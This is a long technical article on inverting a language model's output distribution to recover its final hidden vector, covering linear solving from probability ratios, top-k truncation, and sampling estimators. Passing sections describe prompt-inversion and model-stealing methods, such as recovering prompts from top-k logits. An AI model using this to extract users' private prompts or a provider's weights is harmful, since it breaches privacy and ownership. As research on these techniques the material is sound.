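| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 5,121 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The median KL divergence is below one millionth on all seven models once k reaches d + 1. These figures are for the k most probable tokens. With randomly chosen tokens, the threshold was d + 1 on every model, including the two Llamas.

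With the most probable tokens, the Llama models' KL divergence falls below the 10⁻⁶ cutoff one token early, at k = d, although d tokens give only d − 1 equations and can't determine g. The divergence falls so steeply that it passes this nonzero cutoff before the last equation is added. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median is 10⁻⁴ at k = 0.9d, 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ at k = d and 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ at k = d + 1. With still more tokens, some measured values are slightly negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, so the remaining error is rounding noise. In a synthetic test with a random W and d = 64, the drop is much sharper, from 0.034 at k = d to 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ at k = d + 1.

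The Gemma results confirm only half of the prediction, because Khanbayov and Kurban started at d + 1 tokens and their results don't show whether the error would have dropped with fewer. They treat these models as having soft-capped logits. The logarithm of a probability ratio gives the difference between two capped logits, but the linear equations require uncapped ones. To undo the cap we need each capped logit itself, which is log q_v plus the logarithm of the unknown softmax total. They therefore search over this one unknown number as well as solving for g. They started at d + 1 tokens because the method has no closed-form solution below that.

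The experiment compared distributions, and a KL divergence of 10⁻⁶ doesn't by itself show that the vector is right. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models' logits are close, their internal vectors are close to being linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees much less, because a large error in a very improbable token's logit can leave the divergence almost unchanged. In the paper's bound, the squared distance between the logits is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence, where τ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any token. If τ is 10⁻¹², a KL divergence of 10⁻⁶ on Qwen3-8B's vocabulary would still allow a typical logit error of about 140. Comparing the log-probabilities of rare tokens is therefore a better test of whether g is right than the KL divergence.

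### The ellipsoid constraint

A model's own vectors satisfy one more equation. RMS normalization gives every vector the length √d, which puts it on a sphere, and the learned gains γ_i then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid:

Σ_i (g_i/γ_i)² = d

(Real models add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which puts the vectors very slightly inside the surface.)

This equation can't always replace one of the tokens. With d tokens, the d − 1 linear equations leave a straight line of possible vectors, and the correct vector is where that line meets the ellipsoid. As Khanbayov and Kurban point out, a line can cross an ellipsoid twice, so two possible vectors can remain.

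Suppose the toy model had a normalization step that put every vector on the circle g₁² + g₂² = 1.25, which passes through (1, 0.5). The ratio of A's probability to B's gives the line g₁ − g₂ = 0.5, which crosses the circle at (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, −1). The second vector decodes to (0.114, 0.069, 0.309, 0.509). Both vectors make A 1.65 times as probable as B, but the most probable token is A for the first vector and D for the second. A ratio involving D would show which vector is correct. So would A's probability before any rescaling, which is 0.509 for the first vector and 0.114 for the second. The d + 1 rule assumes that we know only the ratios.

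Layer normalization, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. This adds a linear equation, so d tokens are enough. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's final vectors effectively use even fewer dimensions than this equation allows, only 757 of 768.

If W is unknown, the ellipsoid determines the linear map only up to a rotation, as Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*. The logits give no further information about the rotation because rotating the sphere leaves it unchanged.

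The ellipsoid also provides a check on a solution, because normalization puts every g on its surface, whatever h was. A solution far from the surface can't have come from that model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) tested this in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* with outputs from four open models. They fitted each output with the other models' unembedding matrices and measured how far the resulting vectors were from each model's ellipsoid. The model that produced the output always gave the smallest distance, by several orders of magnitude. So a vector fitted to another model's distribution is probably one that no h can produce.

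### Rounding and near-parallel rows

Small errors in the log-ratios can become large errors in g. Suppose the toy had a fifth token, E, with the row (0.5, 0.51), and we used A, B and E. The differences from A are (−1, 1) and (−0.5, 0.51), which are almost parallel. The exact log-ratios, −0.5 and −0.245, still give (1, 0.5). But if the second is 0.001 too high, the solution moves to (1.1, 0.6), an error in each coordinate a hundred times as large. With D in place of E, an error of 0.001 in log(q_B/q_D) would move each coordinate by only 0.0005.

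Real unembedding matrices have a milder version of this problem. Khanbayov and Kurban looked for a vector that raises every logit by the same amount, since adding it to g would leave the distribution unchanged. None of the seven models has an exact one, but all have a close approximation. For the best candidates, the typical deviation from a uniform rise was 6 to 13 percent of the rise. Log-ratios therefore change only slightly when g moves in that direction.

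The size of the initial error depends on the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has a relative rounding error of up to 0.0039, and FP16 has one of up to 0.00049, according to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026). The absolute error grows with the size of the logits, although only their differences affect the log-ratios. BF16 values are less than 0.01 apart near 1 but 0.5 apart near 100, so logits of 100.1 and 100.2 both round to 100 and their log-ratio becomes zero.

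Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that this can make training fail. The usual optimizer lets the average row of W drift, which shifts all the logits together. In small models that computed their logits in BF16, the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, while models that used 32-bit numbers for the output layer stayed stable. Subtracting the average row from every row of W prevents the drift and leaves every distribution unchanged in exact arithmetic, as *Complete or Sparse* (2026) also proves.

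If we compute the target ourselves, we can take the same precautions for inversion by centring W and using 32-bit numbers or better. If we receive the probabilities already rounded, we can't restore the lost digits, and rare tokens lose the most precision. Rounding to three decimals turns a probability of 0.0004 into zero, which has no logarithm. Using many more than d + 1 tokens helps, because independent errors partly cancel and the extra rows may cover directions that the others barely cover.

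Tests on random matrices can be misleading here. When Khanbayov and Kurban rounded g itself to 8 bits and decoded it, the KL divergence was 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ on a real model but only 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ on a synthetic one.

### When descent is still the better tool

The linear method works best when the target is reachable. For the unreachable target (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1), the ratios among A, B and D give g = (1.386, 0), which decodes to (0.64, 0.16, 0.04, 0.16). The three chosen tokens have the right ratios, but C gets a tenth of the probability it should have. Choosing B, C and D instead swaps the probabilities of A and C, so A is too low. Either way the KL divergence is 0.64 nats, compared with 0.19 for the vector that gradient descent finds. Least squares over all the tokens avoids having to choose three arbitrarily, but it gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones.

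Researchers have used both methods to fit one model's vector to another model's output. Nazir and colleagues wanted to apply a prompt-recovery network trained on Llama 2 Chat to other models, so they used least squares on the tokens that the vocabularies share to find a Llama 2 vector for each output. The recovered prompts scored 84 out of 100 for overlap with the true prompts on Llama 2 Chat's outputs, but only 38 on Mistral 7B's. They suspect that the network depended on features specific to Llama 2, though a poor least-squares fit could also have contributed. For their ellipsoid test, Finlayson and colleagues converted outputs between models by minimizing the cross-entropy instead.

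Descent is also more flexible if we want g to have other properties. The equations stay linear if we penalise g's squared length or its squared distance from a known vector. They become nonlinear if we use a penalty that favours vectors with few nonzero entries, or require g to stay on the ellipsoid, and then we generally need an iterative method.

The linear method needs logits that are linear in the unknown vector. If the model applies a final normalization, we can solve for the normalized vector g first and then take any h that normalizes to it. The method fails if the model averages the outputs of several softmaxes, because their denominators no longer cancel in the probability ratios. It also fails if the unknown vector comes from an earlier layer, because the later layers make the logits nonlinear in it. Gradient descent still applies in both cases, but without the guarantee of a single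 minimum.

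## Keeping only the top k tokens

Gradient descent as described so far needs a target probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the linear method needs at least d + 1 of them. Many stored or published distributions contain far fewer. Top-k truncation keeps the probabilities of the k most likely tokens (the head of the distribution), sets those of the other tokens (the tail) to zero, and divides the kept probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one.

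In the toy example, the target is (0.509, 0.309, 0.069, 0.114), and k = 2 keeps A and B. Their probabilities sum to 0.818, and dividing by that sum gives the truncated target (0.622, 0.378, 0, 0). The tail mass is 0.182. How much truncation harms the reconstruction depends on k and on what we do with the decoded distribution p, which still covers all four tokens.

### Why people truncate

The most common reason to keep only the top k tokens is to save storage. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that saving full distributions for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (Ghita and Desai, 2026) keeps about 15 tokens per position, which fits the targets for some 900 million positions into 116 gigabytes. *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024)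 saves disk space by keeping the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability, and then at most k of those.

Sometimes only the top k tokens are available. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (Shen, Chen and Mao, 2026) uses a teacher interface that returns only the 32 highest logits at each position.

Some people also suspect that the small probabilities are mostly noise, since a softmax gives every token a positive probability, even tokens that make no sense in context. Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026) say in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* that this intuition is behind top-k decoding, where a model draws its next token from the truncated distribution. They found no precise theory of top-k decoding, so they developed one in which the rescaled top-k distribution is the best approximation to the original, by KL divergence, that uses only k tokens.

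This argument is weak when applied to inversion. If q came from the model's own readout, every log-probability in the tail is an exact measurement of g, however implausible the token. The tail may therefore contain a lot of information about the vector even if it contains nothing useful about language.

### Rescaling both distributions

One way to fit a truncated target is to truncate p as well. We keep the decoded probabilities of the retained set S, rescale them to sum to one, and minimize the KL divergence between the two rescaled distributions, q̃ and p̃. Call this the head-only loss:

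L_head(g) = Σ_{v in S} q̃_v log(q̃_v / p̃_v), where p̃_v = exp(w_v·g) / Σ_{u in S} exp(w_u·g)

With only the top k tokens, each update takes little compute because it uses only k rows of W. For Qwen3-8B and k = 256, an update takes about 1/600 as many operations as one with the full vocabulary.

The drawback is that the loss leaves most of g undetermined. It depends only on the ratios among the retained tokens, and so on g only through the k − 1 differences (w_v − w_r)·g from a reference token r. Adding a vector orthogonal to all k − 1 row differences changes none of them. The differences span at most k − 1 of the d dimensions, so at least d − k + 1 independent directions have no gradient at all, as Khanbayov and Kurban prove. For Qwen3-8B and k = 256, that is at least 3,841 of 4,096 directions. (The d + 1 threshold for exact recovery is the point where this count can reach zero.)

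A zero-gradient direction differs from a flat direction, along which the decoded distribution barely changes. Moving along a zero-gradient direction preserves only the ratios among the retained tokens' probabilities, and the probability of the other tokens can change a great deal.

In the toy example with S = {A, B}, the only row difference is (1, −1), so the loss depends only on g₁ − g₂. It is zero whenever g₁ − g₂ = 0.5, that is, for every vector (t + 0.5, t). These vectors include the original, (1, 0.5), but also (−1.5, −2), which decodes to (0.018, 0.011, 0.366, 0.604), with 97 percent of the probability on the two discarded tokens.

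Which of these vectors gradient descent finds depends on where it starts. From (0, 0), every gradient points along the diagonal (1, −1), so the descent never leaves that line and ends at (0.25, −0.25):

| Token | Target q | Decoded at (0.25, −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.509 | 0.311 |
| B | 0.309 | 0.189 |
| C (discarded) | 0.069 | 0.189 |
| D (discarded) | 0.114 | 0.311 |

The probabilities of A and B are in exactly the right ratio, but the discarded token D is tied for the highest probability. The head-only loss has fallen to zero, while the KL divergence from the full target has only fallen from 0.248 to 0.218 nats.

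Gradient descent from zero ends at the shortest vector that fits the retained ratios, if any vector does. Adam may end elsewhere, because rescaling each coordinate separately can add a component in the zero-gradient directions. Khanbayov and Kurban computed the shortest vector directly in their threshold experiment, so their results for small k also show how well the head-only loss would do on a real model. Retaining nearly all the probability doesn't ensure a good reconstruction. With the 256 most probable tokens from Qwen3-1.7B, the reconstruction was 0.485 nats from the true distribution, although on another sample of text the model's top 64 tokens alone held 96 percent of the probability on average.

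A loss of zero also no longer shows that a vector can produce the full target distribution. When k is well below d, the k − 1 equations usually have a solution whatever the target is, so some vector will usually fit the top k tokens perfectly, even for a hand-written distribution that no vector can match in full.

### Truncating only the target

The alternative is to truncate q but leave p normalized over the whole vocabulary. This is the ordinary cross-entropy with zeros in the target, and we can call it the full-softmax loss:

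L_full(g) = −Σ_{v in S} q̃_v log p_v

In distillation, *Let the Data Decide* (2026) truncates the teacher's distribution but leaves the student's whole to keep as much training signal as possible.

Rescaling the target does not change the solution here. Anshumann and colleagues show that without rescaling, the gradient on the logit of token j is Mp_j − q_j, where M is the head mass and q_j is set to zero for discarded tokens. This is M times the gradient with rescaling, p_j − q̃_j, so omitting the rescaling only shortens the steps.

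The discarded tokens now have a target of exactly zero, which softmax can't produce at any finite vector. In the toy example, gradient descent from (0, 0) with a step size of 1 goes as follows:

| Updates | g | Decoded tail mass | KL from the full target, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.248 |
| 2 | (0.953, 0.585) | 0.177 | 0.002 |
| 10 | (1.762, 1.263) | 0.046 | 0.124 |
| 100 | (2.901, 2.401) | 0.005 | 0.497 |
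| 1,000 | (4.051, 3.551) | 0.0005 | 0.912 |

The difference g₁ − g₂ settles at the correct value, 0.5, but the vector keeps growing along (1, 1). Ten times as many updates add only about 1.15 to each coordinate, so someone watching the loss could easily mistake this slow growth for convergence. After two updates the vector is very close to the right answer, but later updates move it away. Stopping early would have worked, but we can't determine from the truncated target when to stop.

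As with any target, a finite minimum exists only if the average row under q̃ is strictly inside the convex hull of the rows. The average is on the boundary exactly when all the retained rows lie on one face of the hull (a corner, an edge or a higher-dimensional side). This happens when some direction u gives all retained tokens the same score, no discarded token a higher score, and at least one discarded token a lower score. Moving g along u then always reduces the loss.

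With k = 1, this always happens if q is reachable and has a single most probable token, because the original vector scores that token above all others and can serve as u. With larger k, u must give all the retained tokens exactly the same score. Many directions do this when k is far below d, but there may be none that also scores the retained tokens above all others. A linear program can check whether one exists for any particular set of tokens.

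If the retained rows share no face, the minimum is finite but still wrong. Keeping A, B and D in the toy example gives the target (0.547, 0.332, 0, 0.122). Their rows don't lie on one edge of the square, and the descent stops at (1.34, 0.64), which decodes to (0.587, 0.291, 0.040, 0.082). Token C has a positive probability despite its target of zero, and the vector is about 30 percent longer than the true one, (1, 0.5). The head-only loss recovers the true vector exactly from the same three tokens, because three is d + 1. As k grows, the head-only loss becomes exact at k = d + 1, while the full-softmax loss stays biased as long as any token is missing.

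*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses the reverse problem, where the vectors are fixed and gradient descent trains W on next-token distributions with many zeros. When the data allow the loss to approach its lower bound, the weights split into two parts. One part converges to values that give the observed tokens the right log-ratios, and the other grows without limit in the direction that separates observed from unobserved tokens by the widest margin. The same happens in the toy example, where g₁ − g₂ stays finite and g grows along (1, 1). Since logits are linear in g as well as in W, the margin rule should also apply to fitting a vector, although the theorem covers only W.

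If the unknown is h instead of g, g can't grow without bound, because normalization keeps it on an ellipsoid. The bias remains, and g moves to the part of the ellipsoid where the loss is smallest.

### The tail's part of the gradient

Both failures come from terms missing from the full gradient. Let H_q and T_q be the average rows of the head and the tail under q, each weighted by its own rescaled probabilities, and define H_p and T_p in the same way for p. Let m_q and m_p be the two tail masses. The average row under q is (1 − m_q)H_q + m_qT_q, or H_q − m_q(H_q − T_q), and the same holds for p. The full gradient is the difference between the two averages, so

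∇KL(q‖p) = (H_p − H_q) + m_q(H_q − T_q) − m_p(H_p − T_p)

The first bracket is the gradient of the head-only loss. Khanbayov and Kurban derive this split and point out that the other two terms are exactly what truncated training leaves out. At the toy example's endpoint, (0.25, −0.25), the first bracket is zero and H − T is (1, 1) under both distributions. The tail mass is 0.182 in the target distribution and 0.5 in the decoded one, so the full gradient is −0.318 × (1, 1). A gradient descent step would move g towards the correct vector, along the one direction in which the head-only loss has no gradient.

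The full-softmax loss includes the last term but not the middle one. The last term pushes probability out of the tail, and the middle term normally balances it by pulling probability back towards the target's tail mass. Without this balance, the gradient isn't zero even at the correct vector. At (1, 0.5) it is −0.182 × (1, 1), so a descent that starts there moves away.

Ghita and Desai give a matching split of the loss itself:

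KL(q‖p) = (1 − m_q) KL_head + m_q KL_tail + KL_mass

KL_head and KL_tail compare the rescaled distributions within the head and the tail respectively, and KL_mass compares the total probability each distribution gives to the head. In the toy example, (0.25, −0.25) also happens to give the correct ratio of C to D, so the whole error of 0.218 nats comes from KL_mass.

If we know the tail mass, we can restore most of the missing pull. Anshumann and colleagues add a "ghost token" to both distributions and give it the total probability of the discarded tokens. In the toy example, fitting A, B and the ghost token recovers (1, 0.5) exactly. On a real model, the extra number removes at most one zero-gradient direction, and the loss is no longer guaranteed to be convex. The ghost token still helped when Anshumann and colleagues used distillation to train small students with 50 retained tokens per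 position. Plain truncation achieved 5 percent of the improvement that full distributions gave over ordinary training, and adding the ghost token raised this to 59 percent.

### Tail mass in real models

There could be many zero-gradient directions that hardly affect the tail mass, in which case fitting the head would nearly determine the tail mass too. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this on 256 text positions, with Qwen3-8B as teacher and Qwen3-0.6B, whose hidden size is 1,024, as student. At each position they computed the gradient of the student's tail mass with respect to its vector, and measured how much of that gradient's length lay in the zero-gradient directions.

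| k | Zero-gradient directions, at least | Share of the tail-mass gradient's length |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 961 of 1,024 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 769 of 1,024 | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 1 of 1,024 | 0.0027 |

The gradient of the head-only loss had no component in the zero-gradient directions beyond rounding error, so the loss leaves tail mass free to change, as the proof requires. But the tail-mass gradient has a smaller share of its length in these directions than expected from the number of directions. At k = 64, the share is 32 percent, compared with about 97 percent for a randomly chosen vector. At least locally, tail mass changes mostly along directions that the retained tokens determine.

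Khanbayov and Kurban also measured tail mass during training. These runs adjusted all the weights of a student network, so they are only indirect evidence about fitting a single vector. The student was Llama-3.2-1B, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B, and k was 256. Without any ordinary next-token loss on the text, the head-only student finished with an average tail mass of 0.078, compared with 0.022 for the teacher and 0.047 for a student trained on full distributions. Both students started at about 0.050, so truncated training moved the tail mass away from the teacher's value. The excess probability went mostly to short, common word fragments such as "re", "pre" and "un", which are plausible in many contexts but rarely among the top candidates.

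Adding the next-token loss reduced the gap between the two students about fourfold, leaving them at 0.054 and 0.047. Without the next-token loss, increasing k reduced the final difference between the student's and teacher's tail masses from 0.279 at k = 16 to 0.057 at k = 256 and 0.005 at k = 4,096. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a larger head leaves less probability in the tail to get wrong.

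This drift doesn't occur in single-vector descent, where the component of g in the zero-gradient directions keeps its initial value. In a network, all positions share the same weights, so an update that suits one position can move another position's vector in any direction. Sharing weights also has an advantage over single-vector descent, because a direction with no gradient at one position usually has one at another. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that with k = 64 and a hidden size of 2,048, about 33 positions are enough for every direction to have a gradient at one or more of them.

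### The dispute over harm

Researchers disagree about whether rescaling makes truncation safe. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without rescaling, and the runs without it were unstable and ended with worse results. They argue that rescaling prevents a student from reducing its loss by moving probability into the tail.

The loophole exists for the loss they used, the reverse KL divergence. Without rescaling, Σ p_v log(p_v/q_v) over the head is lowest when each retained p_v is q_v/e. In the toy example, this lowers A to 0.19 and B to 0.11 and leaves 70 percent of the probability on C and D. Rescaling removes the incentive to move probability into the tail but doesn't penalize doing so, which is Khanbayov and Kurban's objection. Their proof assumes the teacher fixes the retained set in advance, whereas Liu and colleagues' sets also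 depended on the student, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

A larger disagreement is about whether truncation hurts the trained student at all. The clearest evidence of harm comes from pretraining. Anshumann and colleagues trained students of 300 million parameters with the full-softmax loss:

| Training target | Language-modelling loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 tokens | 3.04 | 10.6% |
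| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |
| No teacher | 2.81 | 1.2% |

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from how often it is right. With 25 tokens or fewer, the students did worse than with no teacher. They were also overconfident in their top choices, as expected from the missing middle term. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a penalty of 0.11 nats at k = 128, which disappeared when training mixed the distillation loss with ordinary next-token training at a mixing weight of 0.7.

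In other experiments, truncation hardly lowered task scores. Ghita and Desai distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B with the head-only loss. Students trained on the top 15 tokens scored 47.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 47.4 percent with the full vocabulary, though they diverged more from the teacher's full distribution. This is a fairly weak test of truncation, because every distilled student scored below the original Qwen3-1.7B, so distillation had produced no gain for truncation to reduce. In *CSD* (2026), students trained with k = 16, 128 and 8,192 all had average scores on five tasks within 0.59 points of full-vocabulary training, and k = 128 halved the time per step.

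In Khanbayov and Kurban's comparison of head-only training on the top 1,024 tokens and on full distributions, truncation gave lower perplexity on held-out text for both Qwen3 teachers (18.34 against 18.62, and 13.75 against 13.88). For the other three teachers, targets rebuilt from saved vectors, which are equivalent to full distributions, did better than the top 1,024, but the margin was large only for Gemma-3-4B (14.28 against 15.42). Truncation discards less on Qwen3, where a median of about 0.05 percent of the probability falls outside the top 1,024 tokens, compared with 1.2 percent for Gemma-3-4B. That doesn't explain why full distributions did slightly worse on Qwen3, and Khanbayov and Kurban leave this open.

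In the same paper, k mattered less than the choice of models when the training text was fixed in advance. Raising k from 64 to 1,024 reduced the held-out KL divergence of one teacher-student pair from 0.825 to 0.731, while switching the teacher or student at k = 64 changed it by a factor of up to 1.9. The effect of k was much larger when students trained on their own text with no next-token loss. At positions where the teacher was uncertain, training on the top 100 tokens gave a divergence of 4.03 nats, compared with 0.59 for the full vocabulary. At more certain positions, the figures were 0.45 and 0.42.

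Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ghita and Desai explain their stable scores by noting that their models always output the most probable token, so a test score changes only if the top choice changes at some point. Tail errors can grow without affecting the score. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to predict where truncation would help from how consistently a teacher ranks its tail tokens, but the prediction failed. In all three of their test settings, the divergence from the full distribution kept falling as k rose to 4,096, though the gains beyond 1,024 were under 1 percent.

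Even when behaviour is all that matters, the top k tokens can hold nearly all the probability and still omit a token that affects behaviour. Shen and colleagues trained a model to choose between answering directly and calling an external tool, with a separate teacher for each. On prompts that needed a direct answer, the teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99 percent of its probability, but the token that starts a tool call was among them on only 0.4 percent of prompts. The student gave that token too much probability, and the head-only loss had no gradient on its logit. Adding the token back at every position cut unnecessary tool calls from 14.2 to 3.7 percent, but recall of necessary calls also fell, from 91.5 to 79.1 percent. Ghita and Desai had a similar problem with the tag that closes a model's reasoning. One Nemotron model never produced the tag after training with k = 13 or k = 26, though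 k = 131 worked.

The favourable results are of limited use for inversion. A student starts as a working language model, learns from millions of positions and often has the text itself as a second target, which all help keep its tail reasonable. A vector fitted from zero has only the k retained values to constrain it. To recover the original vector or its full distribution, one should use k above d or, failing that, the largest k the available data allow. A small set can be enough to control just a few candidates, but it should include any token whose probability has to stay low.

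## Resampling tokens during the inversion

Resampling is another way to work with a limited set of tokens, but "top-k resampling" has no settled meaning in work on inversion. The similar term "top-k sampling" is standard in text generation and means drawing the next token from the top-k truncated distribution. Each draw produces a token rather than a vector, so an inversion needs a further step that uses the draws to reconstruct the vector.

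### What the term can mean

Several published inversions use a top-k step without resampling. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* finishes gradient descent and then retrieves the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the fitted vector. It tests them in order of distance and keeps the first one that reproduces the hidden state. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) also searches only the K nearest tokens. It adds a second list of candidates from a language model's predictions, because words like "of" and punctuation marks are hard to tell from other tokens by distance alone.

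*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) presents SODA, an algorithm that searches for a prompt whose output logits match the target logits. It can work from just the k largest target logits. SODA clears Adam's running averages every 50 steps and resamples its starting point by restarting from random values every 1,500 steps.

On a small model with d = 768, SODA exactly recovered 35 percent of prompts of one to three random tokens from the top 10 logits at a single output position. With the top 100 logits it recovered 92 percent, and with all 50,257 it recovered 99.9 percent. A hundred logits are too few to determine a vector with 768 coordinates, but they can be enough to identify one prompt from a finite list. From output text without any logits, SODA recovered only 17 percent of the prompts, even with 100 output tokens.

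For fitting a vector to a distribution, "top-k resampling" could reasonably mean any of these operations:

- drawing tokens from the target once and fitting the vector to their frequencies
- drawing new tokens at every step of the descent
- choosing the top-k set again at every step, from the tokens that the current vector makes most probable.

The last operation involves no random draws. When an operation does draw tokens, it can draw them from the full target q or from its top-k truncation, and this choice determines which vector the descent approaches.

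### Fitting the frequencies of drawn tokens

Suppose we draw n tokens from q and let q̂ be their observed frequencies. Minimizing the cross-entropy against q̂ works as before, and at the minimum the average row under p equals the average of the drawn tokens' rows:

Wᵀp = Wᵀq̂

In the toy example, 100 draws might give 55 A's, 28 B's, 6 C's and 11 D's. The drawn tokens' rows then average (0.49, 0.17), compared with (0.440, 0.195) under the true q, so the fitted vector is (1.12, 0.46) instead of (1, 0.5).

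We can work out the typical size of this error. Assume that q is reachable, let g be the vector that decodes to it, and let H be the Hessian of the loss at g. A small change in the vector changes the average decoded row by H times that change, so the fitted vector ĝ satisfies

ĝ − g ≈ H⁻¹(Wᵀq̂ − Wᵀq)

The bracket is the error in an average of n independent draws. Its covariance is the covariance of a single drawn row divided by n. Since p equals q at g, the covariance of a drawn row is H itself, so the covariance of the fitted vector is

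H⁻¹(H/n)H⁻¹ = H⁻¹/n

In the toy example, both diagonal entries of H⁻¹ are 2.74, so 100 draws give a standard error of √(2.74/100), or about 0.17, in each coordinate. Reducing this to 0.017 takes 10,000 draws.

The linear method uses the same draws less efficiently. Solving from the observed log-ratios of A, B and D gives standard errors of 0.22 and 0.17 in the two coordinates, and the method fails if any of the three tokens is never drawn.

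Near the minimum, the KL divergence for the decoded distribution is half the squared error weighted by H. This weighting cancels the H⁻¹, leaving an average of d/(2n) nats. In the toy example, the average is 0.01 nats with 100 draws. For Qwen3-8B, where d is 4,096, reaching the same average would take about 205,000 draws.

Recovering the activation vector can require a very large number of sampled tokens. Along a direction whose curvature is 10⁻⁶, the standard error after n draws is 1,000/√n, so a million draws still leave an error of about one unit.

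These formulas also assume that n is large enough for the fit to have a finite minimum. In the toy example, the fitted vector grows without bound if all the drawn tokens lie on one edge of the square formed by the rows. With 10 draws, this happens 14 percent of the time, usually because neither C nor D is drawn. On a real model, many draws from a confident distribution may contain only a few different tokens, so the problem can persist at much larger n. A penalty on the length of g keeps the solution finite but biases it somewhat towards zero.

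If the draws come from the top k tokens instead, their frequencies approach the truncated target q̃. More draws reduce the sampling noise but don't correct the bias from truncation. If we keep A, B and D but leave p normalized over all four tokens, the fitted vector approaches (1.34, 0.64), the biased answer from the previous section. After 10,000 draws, the sampling error is about 0.02 per coordinate, but the first coordinate is still 0.34 too large.

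With only tokens A and B, this loss still has no finite minimum, however many tokens we draw. Rescaling p over the two tokens still determines only g₁ − g₂, and 100 draws give that difference to within about 0.21.

Noarov and colleagues note that many popular models, including the GPT series, Gemini and Claude, offer truncated sampling as an option or use it by default. If someone estimates a distribution by repeatedly querying a model with truncation on, a token that never appears in a million responses may still have a substantial probability in the model's untruncated distribution.

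### Drawing fresh tokens at each step

We can draw m new tokens for every update instead of fixing one sample in advance. The gradient estimate is the average row under p minus the average of the m drawn rows. If the draws come from q, the estimate is correct on average, and the procedure is a form of stochastic gradient descent.

With a fixed step size, the vector approaches the right answer but keeps moving around it. Along a direction of curvature λ, each update multiplies the existing error by 1 − ηλ and adds noise with variance η²λ/m. The two effects balance when the variance of the error is

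η / (m(2 − ηλ))

For small steps, the variance of the error is about η/(2m) in every direction, where η is the step size and m is the number of draws per update. In the toy example, a step size of 0.1 and one draw per update leave a typical error of 0.23 per coordinate, however long the descent runs.

Gradually shrinking the steps makes the vector converge. We can also keep the step size small and average the vectors from many updates. Over T updates of m draws each, the covariance of the average is about H⁻¹/(mT), the same as if we had fitted the frequencies of all mT draws at once. Fresh draws therefore provide no more information per token than a fixed sample, and their only advantage is that we can keep collecting tokens while the descent runs.

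Fresh draws from the top k lead to the truncated answer, just as a fixed sample does.

Sampling has been much more successful in distillation. Anshumann and colleagues replaced the top-k targets in their student training with tokens drawn from the teacher's full distribution, and stored each token's frequency. To test the idea, they compared the resulting gradients with the gradient from full distributions over one training batch:

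| Target | Angle from the full gradient | Length relative to the full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Top 12 tokens | 58° | 2.4 |
| Top 50 | 48° | 1.8 |
| Top 300 | 30° | 1.3 |
| 12 sampled tokens | 4° | 1.0 |

The trained students showed the same pattern. A student of 300 million parameters reached a language-modelling loss of 2.75 when trained on an average of 12 different sampled tokens per position, the same as with full distributions, but 2.87 when trained on the top 12 tokens. In a larger run, a student of 3 billion parameters reached 2.34 with full distributions, 2.35 with 12 sampled tokens, 2.40 with the top 50 and 2.50 with the top 12. Both truncated students did worse than a model trained without a teacher, which reached 2.37.

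Twelve sampled tokens can be enough when each update averages over a large batch of text positions, because independent errors at different positions mostly cancel. Truncation error has a similar direction at many positions, so it doesn't cancel. Inverting a single distribution uses only one position, so this averaging isn't available. If the stored record contains 12 draws, every update uses the same 12, and their error stays in the fitted vector.

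We can draw tokens from a distribution other than q if we reweight the draws to compensate. Anshumann and colleagues drew tokens in proportion to q_vᵗ, where the exponent t controls how strongly the draws favour probable tokens. Varying t between 0.8 and 1.2 made little difference. With t = 0, which makes every token equally likely to be drawn, the estimates were so noisy that training diverged.

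### An exact head and a sampled tail

Pure sampling spends most of its draws on tokens whose probabilities we may already know. A better method computes the contribution of the top k tokens exactly and samples only from the rest. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, use such an estimator to train lenses. If S is the set of top k tokens and t₁ to t_m are draws from a distribution r over the tail, the estimated loss is

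L̂(g) = Σ_{v in S} q_v log(q_v/p_v) + (1/m) Σ_i (q_{t_i}/r_{t_i}) log(q_{t_i}/p_{t_i})

Neither distribution is rescaled over S, and p remains normalized over the whole vocabulary. The factor q/r, called an importance weight, corrects for how often each token is sampled. If r gives a token twice the probability that q does, the token appears twice as often as it would under q, but each appearance counts half as much.

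To see why the estimate is unbiased, consider the average value of one sampled term. Token v comes up with probability r_v, so the average is

Σ_{v not in S} r_v (q_v/r_v) log(q_v/p_v) = Σ_{v not in S} q_v log(q_v/p_v)

This equals the tail's part of the full KL divergence, and adding the head's part gives the whole. r only needs to give positive probability to every tail token that has positive probability under q. The gradient is also unbiased, because neither the draws nor the weights depend on g, so the order of averaging and differentiating doesn't matter.

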